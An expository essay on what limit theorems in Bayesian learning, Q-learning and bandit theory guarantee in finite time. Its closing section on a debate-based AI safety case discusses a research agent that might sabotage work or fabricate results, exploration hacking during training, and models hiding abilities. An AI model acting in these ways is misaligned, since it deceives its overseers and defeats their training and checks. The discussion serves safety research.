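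Zaffora Blando concludes in *Pride and Probability* that Lévy's theorem shows that anyone whose beliefs obey the laws of probability, including the rule for infinite sums discussed below, must expect to learn from experience. On this account, the theorem does not show that Bayesian learning is reliable from an outside point of view.

### Belot's charge of immodesty

In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) considers it a fault that Bayesians must be certain they will succeed, even on problems where success is the exception.

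In one of Belot's problems, a learner watches a sequence of 0s and 1s and judges whether it belongs to a certain set, such as the sequences that contain only 0s from some point on. Any finite amount of data fits both answers. Belot therefore considers open-minded priors. With such a prior, whatever the data so far, some continuation would raise the probability of "yes" to at least 1/2 and another would lower it below 1/2.

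One such prior gives probability 1/2 to fair coin tosses producing the whole sequence. Otherwise, coin tosses produce only the first L bits and the rest are 0s, where L is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, and so on. A learner with this prior assigns probability above 1/2 to "only 0s from some point onward" whenever the current run of 0s is longer than everything before it.

1. Start with a 1, which lowers the learner's probability to 33%.
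2. Show 0s until the probability exceeds 1/2. Two are enough here, and they raise it to 58%.
3. Show another 1, which lowers the probability again, and repeat.

The 1s then come at positions 1, 4, 10, 22, 46 and so on. The right answer is "no", because the 1s never stop. But the learner's probability for "yes" never settles. It rises to about 57% before each later 1 and then drops close to zero, for instance to about one in four million at position 22. Yet the learner's prior gives probability zero to the whole set of sequences on which this happens.

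Belot proves that an open-minded prior fails in this way for typical sequences, where "typical" is again a topological notion. A set is small if it consists of countably many pieces that are each negligible in the sense explained for Lin's ravens, and a property is typical if the sequences without it form a small set. After any data, some continuation will force the learner to change its mind again. For each k, the sequences that force fewer than k changes are therefore negligible, so those that force only finitely many form a small set.

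Belot contrasts this with estimating the bias of a coin, where any prior that gives some probability to every range of biases is practically guaranteed to succeed. The learner is equally confident about both problems. If a chance process has infinitely many possible outcomes, a learner may do worse than remain undecided and become ever more certain of a false hypothesis, even though its prior gave positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true one.

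### Replies to Belot

Simon Huttegger, whom Zaffora Blando quotes, replied that topology is a theory of closeness and probability is a theory of rational belief, and that there is no reason to expect one to constrain the other. Coin tosses support this. With probability 1, the frequency of heads for a fair coin tends to 1/2, but the sequences for which it does so form a small set in Belot's sense. It would still be odd to call someone arrogant for expecting about half of a long series of fair tosses to be heads. For a sequence that is typical in Belot's sense, the frequency has no limit at all, so even Reichenbach's straight rule has no limit to estimate.

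Huttegger also proposed a framework that does not distinguish between events if telling them apart would take infinitely many observations. Zaffora Blando instead asks which problems Belot's objection applies to. A learner converges to the truth in every possible world if it is estimating a continuous quantity, such as a temperature whose binary digits it learns one by one, and its prior gives every finite string of data nonzero probability. The same holds for any question that a finite amount of data is certain to settle. But every sufficiently complex class of problems contains some where success is the exception in Belot's sense.

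Elga (2015) points out in *Bayesian humility* that the charge applies only to Bayesians who accept countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of infinitely many mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Suppose Dan rejects this rule. He gives probability 1/2 to all ravens being black and 1/2 to some exception, but probability zero to the first exception being number k, for every k. Seeing any finite number of black ravens doesn't change these probabilities, because he was already certain that those ravens would be black. He therefore gives probability 1/2 to never finding out the truth. This makes him modest, but he also learns nothing from seeing a million black ravens.

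Not everyone who rejects countable additivity is as badly off as Dan. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) examines which guarantees remain without it. With countable additivity, a learner that is certain to converge can set aside some event of probability at most, say, 1%, and outside that event there is a waiting time for every level of accuracy, much like Bob's ten ravens. In 2021, Michael Nielsen published a theorem about when this holds for learners who reject countable additivity. Khan and colleagues show that half of the theorem is false. They construct a learner that meets Nielsen's conditions and is certain to converge, but for which no single event of small probability works for every level of accuracy. For any fixed level such an event does exist, so the difference would hardly matter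 to a user who needs only one level. They also show that some learners who reject countable additivity keep the full guarantee.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Reichenbach's argument depends on the claim that the straight rule succeeds if any method does. In 1963, Putnam proved that no computable method for predicting the next observation has this property. He was criticising Carnap's attempt to define numerically how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Schulte explains that Putnam asked whether the true generalisation would eventually receive a degree of support above 1/2, whichever generalisation was true.

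The proof uses the same construction as Lattimore and Hutter's later proof about computable agents. A program runs the method and outputs the opposite of each prediction, so the method is wrong every time, although another computable method could predict the sequence perfectly by running that program.

For example, suppose a method predicts whichever of 0 and 1 has been more frequent so far, and predicts 1 if there is a tie. We construct a sequence by making each bit the opposite of the method's prediction. The method first predicts 1, so the first bit is 0. It then predicts 0, so the second bit is 1. This makes a tie, and the sequence continues 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. The pattern is simple, but the method gets every bit wrong. The straight rule still succeeds by Reichenbach's standard, because its estimate for the frequency of 1s tends to the correct value of 1/2. We could extend the method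 to recognise alternating sequences, but the same construction would then give another sequence that defeats the extended method.

Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable pattern, but it isn't computable itself. Using it to escape Putnam's diagonal argument therefore means widening the class of acceptable methods from computable ones to those that a program can approximate ever more closely. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2019), Tom Sterkenburg argues that this strategy fails too, because the diagonal argument also works against the larger class.

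Computability also limits what a learner can find out from random data. *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) studies methods that test hypotheses about the mean of a random quantity and may keep revising their answer. It identifies exactly which sets of hypotheses allow a computable method that almost surely makes only finitely many errors. For some properties of the mean, no such method exists.

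Putnam suggested a method that tests hypotheses as people propose them and keeps each one until the evidence contradicts it. If someone eventually proposes the true pattern, the method will come to accept it and never abandon it. Putnam's argument implies that no computer program can generate a list of hypotheses that covers every computable pattern and in which every hypothesis always yields a prediction. The guarantee therefore depends on someone proposing the true pattern, and there is no limit on how long that might take.

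## What a designer can infer about finite time

Designers usually have a deadline, and by Salmon's objection, convergence alone does not limit what a learner does before it. Any conclusion about that period therefore needs a further premise. The table lists five premises that a theorist or an engineer might add to the statement that the error tends to zero.

| Addition | What the designer may conclude | What can still go wrong |
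|---|---|---|
| A rate | How much more data a given improvement takes, once the rate applies | Nobody knows when it starts to apply |
| Explicit constants | How much data is enough, if the environment's parameters have certain values | The true values may be worse |
| Parameters the designer can know | A budget, fixed before training | The budget may be unaffordable |
| A bound valid at every time at once | A limit on the error whenever the designer looks | The limit may still be too high at the deadline |
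| A reliable signal of convergence | The learner is good enough when the signal appears | The signal may come too late or never |

Suppose an engineer estimates a policy's success rate by running it many times. By the law of large numbers, the observed rate tends to the true rate as the number of runs, n, grows. The typical error shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Hoeffding's inequality gives an explicit margin: after n runs, the observed rate is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.043. The engineer can use this formula for planning because it contains no unknown quantities.

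This margin holds for a number of runs chosen beforehand. If an engineer checks after every run and would stop at any surprising result, the true rate will almost surely fall outside the margin at some point. One remedy is to allow a failure probability of only δ/(n(n + 1)) at run n. These probabilities add up to δ, so all the margins hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. This makes the margin after 1,000 runs about twice as wide, at 0.094.

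The engineer can also use margins of this kind to decide when to stop testing. To find the better of two policies, the engineer runs both equally often until their intervals no longer overlap. At 95% overall confidence, this takes about 4,200 runs of each policy if the success rates are 0.6 and 0.5, and about 620,000 if they are 0.51 and 0.5. The engineer can use this rule without knowing the gap between the rates, but can't predict how long the test will take. If the rates are equal, the intervals will probably overlap forever.

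### Q-learning with shrinking steps

Q-learning shows how little a rate may be worth. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the algorithm replaces Q(s, a), its estimate of the discounted reward to expect, with

(1 − η) · Q(s, a) + η · (r + γ · the highest estimate in s′),

where the step size η is between 0 and 1. The estimates converge with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the step sizes for each pair add up to infinity, and their squares have a finite sum. The step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet these conditions, and they look like a natural choice because they turn a running estimate into a plain average.

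Szepesvári proved in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning* (1997) that with steps of this kind and γ above 1/2, the error after t steps is almost surely at most B/t^(R(1 − γ)), where R is the sampling frequency of the rarest state-action pair divided by that of the most common. Even if the agent samples all pairs equally, so that R = 1, the exponent is only 0.01 when γ is 0.99. Halving the bound then takes 2^100, or about 10³⁰, times as much data. If the agent samples the rarest pair half as often as the most common, halving the bound takes 2^200 times as much. The theorem gives no value for B, which depends heavily on the unknown transition probabilities and rewards.

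Szepesvári's result is an upper bound, so by itself it doesn't show that Q-learning is ever this slow. But Q-learning is this slow on an MDP with one state, one action and no reward. The true value is 0. If the estimate starts at 1, it is close to t^(−(1 − γ)) after t updates, because update t multiplies it by 1 − (1 − γ)/t. With γ = 0.99, it is still 0.87 after a million updates, even though the data contain no noise. The estimate falls slowly because each update moves it towards 99% of its own current value, by a step that soon becomes tiny.

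Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, proved that with step sizes of 1/t, the learning time can grow exponentially in 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. With step sizes of 1/t^ω, for ω between 1/2 and 1, the learning time grows only polynomially. The table shows the one-state example with several step sizes.

| Step size at update t | Estimate after 1,000 updates | Estimate after a million | Updates needed to reach 1/2 |
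|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 0.93 | 0.87 | about 10³⁰ |
| 1/t^0.8 | 0.86 | 0.47 | about 700,000 |
| 1/t^0.6 | 0.69 | 0.002 | about 4,300 |
| 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t) | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| 0.1 throughout | 0.37 | about 10⁻⁴³⁴ | 693 |

The fourth schedule also shrinks like 1/t in the long run, but it starts shrinking about 100 steps later and ends up 100 times larger. Since γ is part of the objective, the designer knows it and can set this schedule in advance.

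The example overstates the benefit of large steps because it has no noise. With random transitions, a constant step size keeps the estimates fluctuating forever, so a designer who wants fast early progress and a small final error has to reduce the step size at some point. *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LDTZ learning rate and its generalization* (2026) studies step sizes of the form η(1 − t/n)^ν, which stay nearly constant early in a run of n updates and fall to zero at the end. Near the end of the run, the error is of order n^(−ν/(2(ν + 1))), which is n^(−3/8) for ν = 3. The schedule depends on n, so the user must choose n before training starts.

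### Bounds a designer can calculate

*Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2021) collects the sample bounds for different step sizes and proves a sharper one. The bounds assume a simulator that can produce a transition from any state and action on request. The table omits constants and logarithms. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The last column uses ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, which makes the largest possible value 100.

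| Method | Total samples | Samples per state-action pair |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, steps 1/t | 2^(1/(1 − γ)) · SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | 5 × 10³⁸ |
| Q-learning, steps 1/t^0.8 | SA · [1/((1 − γ)⁵ε^2.5) + 1/(1 − γ)⁵] | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Q-learning, steps 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t) or a suitable constant | SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | 4 × 10⁸ |
| Estimate the transition probabilities, then plan | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | 4 × 10⁶ |

Chen and colleagues extend the bound in the third row to every useful value of ε. They also present an MDP with four states and two actions in which plain Q-learning, with either kind of step, needs on the order of 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) updates, up to logarithms. The extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) compared with the last row is therefore a property of the algorithm, and it arises from taking the highest of several noisy estimates. If two actions are both worth 0 and a fair coin sets each estimate to 1 or −1, the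 higher estimate is 1 three times out of four, so its average is 0.5. Q-learning feeds this overestimate into later updates.

None of these formulas is a budget until someone supplies the constants. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, do so for the method in the last row. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the planned policy is within ε of optimal after

37² · ln(16SA/δ)/((1 − γ)³ε²)

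samples of each state-action pair. For ten states, two actions, γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is 12 billion samples per pair, or 240 billion in total. The version without constants and logarithms would have given one million per pair. The number of states has little effect on the cost per pair: with a million states and ten actions it rises only to 30 billion.

A designer can use this bound to plan for a deadline, since they know or choose every quantity in it. Zurek and Chen also prove that no method that fixes its sampling plan beforehand can improve on the bound in the worst case by more than a constant factor. But the constant 37² comes from their proof, and a particular MDP may need far fewer samples.

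An agent that learns by acting, without such a simulator, has much weaker guarantees. Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989, and Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026) give what they call the first regret bound for its classical online form in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*. If the agent explores suitably, its regret after N steps is at most roughly of order N^(9/10). The bound on the average loss per step therefore shrinks like N^(−1/10), so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many steps. For another common exploration rule, which chooses actions with higher estimated values more often, the bound grows almost linearly when the best action is only slightly better than the next best.

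### A logarithm that starts late

For bandits with random payoffs, theorists know the lowest possible growth of regret, including the constant. Suppose one arm pays 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that if a learner's expected number of bad pulls grows more slowly than every power of n, whatever the success rates, then this number must eventually be at least about ln(n)/d. Here d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the worse arm and the better one:

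d = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much evidence one pull of the worse arm provides, on average, against the possibility that this arm also succeeds 60% of the time. To keep the probability of being wrong about this down to about 1/n, a learner needs evidence of about ln n, which takes 49 · ln n pulls. Each pull reduces expected reward by 0.1, so the regret is about 4.9 · ln n.

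| Steps | 4.9 · ln n | Regret from tossing a coin at each step | Regret from always pulling the worse arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.6 | 5 | 10 |
| 275 | 27.5 | 13.8 | 27.5 |
| 1,000 | 33.8 | 50 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 45.1 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 67.7 | 50,000 | 100,000 |

The formula exceeds the largest possible regret until about step 275, and the regret from choosing at random until about step 630. The theorem is still true, because it describes only the limit. With success rates of 0.51 and 0.5, the formula exceeds the largest possible regret until about step 54,500. A user who doesn't know the gap between the success rates cannot tell when the formula starts giving possible values.

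Like learner B, an algorithm that attains the Lai–Robbins bound could pull the worse arm for its first million steps. It would lose an extra 100,000 in reward, but the limit of the ratio of its regret to ln n would stay the same.

### When the average hides rare disasters

Good algorithms don't waste their first million steps, but optimality in the Lai–Robbins sense can cause a subtler problem. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) studies algorithms that attain the Lai–Robbins bound, including Thompson sampling and KL-UCB. For each arm, KL-UCB calculates the highest success rate that is plausible given the results so far, then pulls the arm where this rate is highest. The standard for plausibility loosens over time, so KL-UCB eventually returns to neglected arms.

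Suppose the better arm fails on its first k pulls. In a simple version of KL-UCB, its highest plausible success rate at step t is 1 − t^(−1/k), which stays below 0.5 until step 2^k, so the algorithm will neglect the arm until at least about then. Ten initial failures have a probability of 0.4^10, or about one in 9,500, and they delay the algorithm until at least about step 1,000, with a regret of about 100. Twenty have a probability of about one in 90 million, and the delay lasts until at least about step one million, with a regret of about 100,000.

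The tail is heavier for most continuous payoffs. Fan and Glynn prove that the probability of a regret above x is then about 1/x on a logarithmic scale, for x from a small power of the number of steps, n, up to a fixed fraction of n. For normally distributed payoffs with a standard deviation of 1 and a gap of 0.1, the regret after a million steps is typically about 280, but very roughly one run in 10,000 has a regret above 10,000. The mean regret grows like ln n, but the mean squared regret grows at least roughly as fast as n, so a user who especially dislikes large losses would not consider these algorithms optimal.

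The user may not notice a bad run. Fan and Glynn show that in runs with large regret, the averages of the worse arms look normal. The best arm had poor results early on, and the algorithm then collected too little new evidence about it.

A small error in the designer's assumptions can also greatly increase average regret. If KL-UCB is set up for normal payoffs with a certain variance and the best arm's true variance is larger, expected regret can grow like a power of n instead of a logarithm. If the error is large enough, the power is close to 1. The remedy is to explore more than the asymptotically optimal amount. Doubling the exploration reduces the probability of losing more than x from about 1/x to about 1/x², but it also roughly doubles expected regret. In the example, the chance of losing more than 10,000 falls from about one in 10,000 to about one in 100 million. A designer with one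 important run would probably accept the higher expected regret, although the resulting algorithm is no longer asymptotically optimal.

Asymptotic analysis can still reveal a weakness that worst-case bounds do not show. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, study bandits in which each arm is a known vector and its average payoff is the inner product with an unknown vector θ, so pulling one arm can give information about another. One example has the arms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1 − ε, αε), with θ = (1, 0). The first arm is best, the third is almost as good, and the second pays nothing on average. But pulling the second arm is the way to tell the other two apart with the smallest total loss of payoff, because it directly measures the second coordinate of θ, on which they differ.

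For α = 2 and ε = 0.01, the lowest achievable regret grows like 8 · ln n if the learner uses the second arm, and like 200 · ln n if that arm is unavailable. Thompson sampling and algorithms that pull whichever arm might plausibly be best soon stop pulling the second arm. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that neither approach can attain the optimal rate in general, and that both can be arbitrarily far from it.

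A learner with a short deadline has less reason to care. Always pulling the third arm adds only 0.01 regret per step, for a total below 8 · ln n until about step 7,100. *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) nevertheless found that the standard optimistic method and Thompson sampling did much worse than its own algorithms in experiments on this kind of instance. The best of its algorithms was comparable to one known to be asymptotically optimal, so asymptotic performance was a good guide to the better method in these experiments. Lattimore and Szepesvári are similarly modest, describing asymptotic analysis as a first step towards finite-time bounds for particular instances.

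### Using a measured learning curve

If nobody can calculate the constants, an engineer can try to estimate them by fitting a curve to the early results, then extend the curve to predict later ones. These forecasts can be far better than a worst-case bound. For instance, the reachability algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues settled on a policy at stage 2 in the median benchmark, when its proof guaranteed very little.

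Extrapolation has worked best for large neural networks. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, reviews evidence that their test loss falls towards some floor as a power of the amount of data, with exponents that are stable over five or six orders of magnitude. Novikov quotes an exponent of about 0.34, which means that halving the distance to the floor takes about 7.7 times as much data. A designer who has measured several points on such a curve has good grounds for forecasting the loss with twice as much data.

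Novikov also describes a simple model in which a learner masters each situation the first time it meets it, so its error is the probability that the next situation is new. The error falls exponentially if all situations are equally common, but follows a power law if their frequencies do. The shape of the curve then reflects how often the situations occur more than how the learner works. At least three different mechanisms produce power-law curves, and Novikov argues that in practice one can't identify the mechanism from the curve.

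The same model shows how an extrapolation can fail. In environment A, 100 situations are equally likely. Environment B keeps 99 of these at 1% each but replaces the last with a million rare situations that share the remaining 1%.

| Examples | Error in A | Error in B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.372 |
| 200 | 0.134 | 0.143 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.010 |
| 10,000,000 | practically 0 | 0.009 |

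With 1,000 test cases, the difference at 200 examples is smaller than the typical sampling error. An engineer who fits an exponential at that point will forecast an error of about 0.00004 after 1,000 examples. This forecast is right in A and wrong by a factor of more than 200 in B, where the error then barely changes for millions of examples.

Conversely, performance can improve after a long plateau. In grokking, a network learns its training examples, shows no progress on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly generalises almost perfectly. Novikov notes that the plateau can last 100 to 1,000 times as long as the first phase. A rule that stops training after a long period without improvement would stop too early. Test error can also rise before it falls again, and a power law can change its exponent at some scale. However, some apparent jumps come from scoring answers only as right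 or wrong, and disappear with a continuous score.

The training data may also differ from the data the system receives in use. Novikov considers four situations with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% in use. With only five training examples, omitting the rarest situation gives the best average performance. The expected score is then 84%, although the system has learned nothing about 5% of the cases it will handle. If those cases are the dangerous ones, the average curve is the wrong one to extrapolate.

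So a designer can use a measured curve in place of the missing constants when the forecast extends the curve only a little, the data source stays the same, and the average is what matters. A record of earlier forecasts also helps. By the earlier calculation for fresh test examples, 59 successes on 59 independent, comparable runs would show with 95% confidence that a forecasting method fails on fewer than 5% of such runs. But developers of the largest models seldom have 59 comparable runs, partly because they deliberately make each new model different from the last.

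### A safety case built on a limit

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has made limit guarantees part of a plan for arguing that real AI systems are safe. Its Alignment Team names "honesty and asymptotic guarantees" as the initial focus of its 2025 research agenda. The team organises research around safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. It first sketches such an argument, leaving gaps where evidence is missing, then invites other researchers to help fill them.

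*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) applies this plan to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent by debate, in which AI systems argue about the answer to a question and a human judge decides who wins. Debate is meant to make a false answer hard to defend, because a capable opponent can point out its flaws.

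Hilton (2025), in *UK AISI Alignment Team*, describes the approach as combining theory about training equilibria with empirical evidence about the results of training. At an equilibrium, no debater could do better by changing its strategy. A theorem might show that debaters are honest at equilibrium, but training ends after a finite time, and the theorem doesn't establish how close the system is to equilibrium by then. The sketch uses four claims to connect the theory to the results of training.

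1. The agent has become good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest during deployment, because training continues.
4. The deployment can tolerate some errors.

The first claim takes the place of a convergence rate. The natural evidence for it is a score that has stopped rising, but a score can also level off because the agent has stopped exploring. Suppose an honest strategy would score 0.9, the agent's present strategy scores 0.7, and the agent tries the honest one in only one episode in a million. After 100,000 episodes, there is a 90% chance that the agent has never tried the honest strategy, in which case training has had no chance to reinforce it. The developer sees a steady 0.7, much as a user of KL-UCB sees nothing odd in a bad run.

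A capable agent might neglect the better arm on purpose, rather than by bad luck as a bandit algorithm does. In exploration hacking, a model avoids certain behaviour during training so that training can't reinforce it. The sketch therefore requires a guarantee that the agent explores enough, which it calls a major gap. It says researchers know very little about how serious exploration hacking is or how to prevent it. The research directions it suggests include interpretability, which studies a network's internal workings, and deliberately building models that hack their exploration to test countermeasures on.

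The second claim has to hold near the equilibrium as well as at it. Suppose an agent's average score is within 0.1% of the best possible. Like a bound on total regret, this figure doesn't distinguish many slight flaws from a few severe ones, so one answer in 1,000 could be a complete fabrication. An agent that answers 10,000 questions a day could fabricate ten answers a day, and it might choose which ten. Direct testing could put a bound on the rate, but showing with 95% confidence that it is below one in a million takes about three million checked answers with no failures. That bound would apply only if the agent behaved the same way in use as in testing.

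More training doesn't correct for a judge's systematic errors. If people consistently find a certain kind of false argument convincing, debate rewards that argument, and an agent will use it more as it approaches equilibrium. In that case the agent converges to the wrong behavior, so even a fast, proven rate of convergence would not make it honest. The sketch lists systematic human error as an open problem and suggests designing debate protocols that reduce its effect.

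Under the third claim, a new waiting time starts whenever the work changes, because continued training can correct a new kind of error only after the error has occurred and someone has noticed it. Whether this is soon enough depends on the fourth claim. If a false result only wastes a week, the company can check important findings twice and accept the rest. If a single action could cause irreversible harm, the average error rate matters much less, for the same reason as in environments with traps.

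An honest agent might still be unsafe, because the debates concern answers to questions, while a research agent also writes code, runs experiments and decides what to look at. The sketch says that researchers need to understand better how far answering honestly, without pretending to be aligned, leads to aligned actions during research.

The limit theorem is still useful in this argument. If dishonesty wins at equilibrium, the developer knows that more training is unlikely to help and can reject the protocol before building anything. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* accordingly asks under what conditions methods for supervising stronger systems have desirable equilibria, and holds that high assurance will require formal guarantees as well as observation. If honesty wins, the developer knows to look for evidence of good exploration and of closeness to equilibrium. At present, the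 argument depends mostly on that evidence, and the sketch acknowledges that it leaves open how to obtain some of it.

Other parts of the institute's programme look for stronger premises. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* calls for proofs of when agents cannot exploit their rewards or hide their abilities, including by withholding them during training. In a separate statement of its priorities, UK AISI lists "behavioural worst-case guarantees" among the methods it wants to fund. Such a guarantee for a trained network would cover rare inputs that have little effect on an average score. The speed of convergence would also not matter for the properties it covered, because the guarantee would apply to the network that training actually produced.
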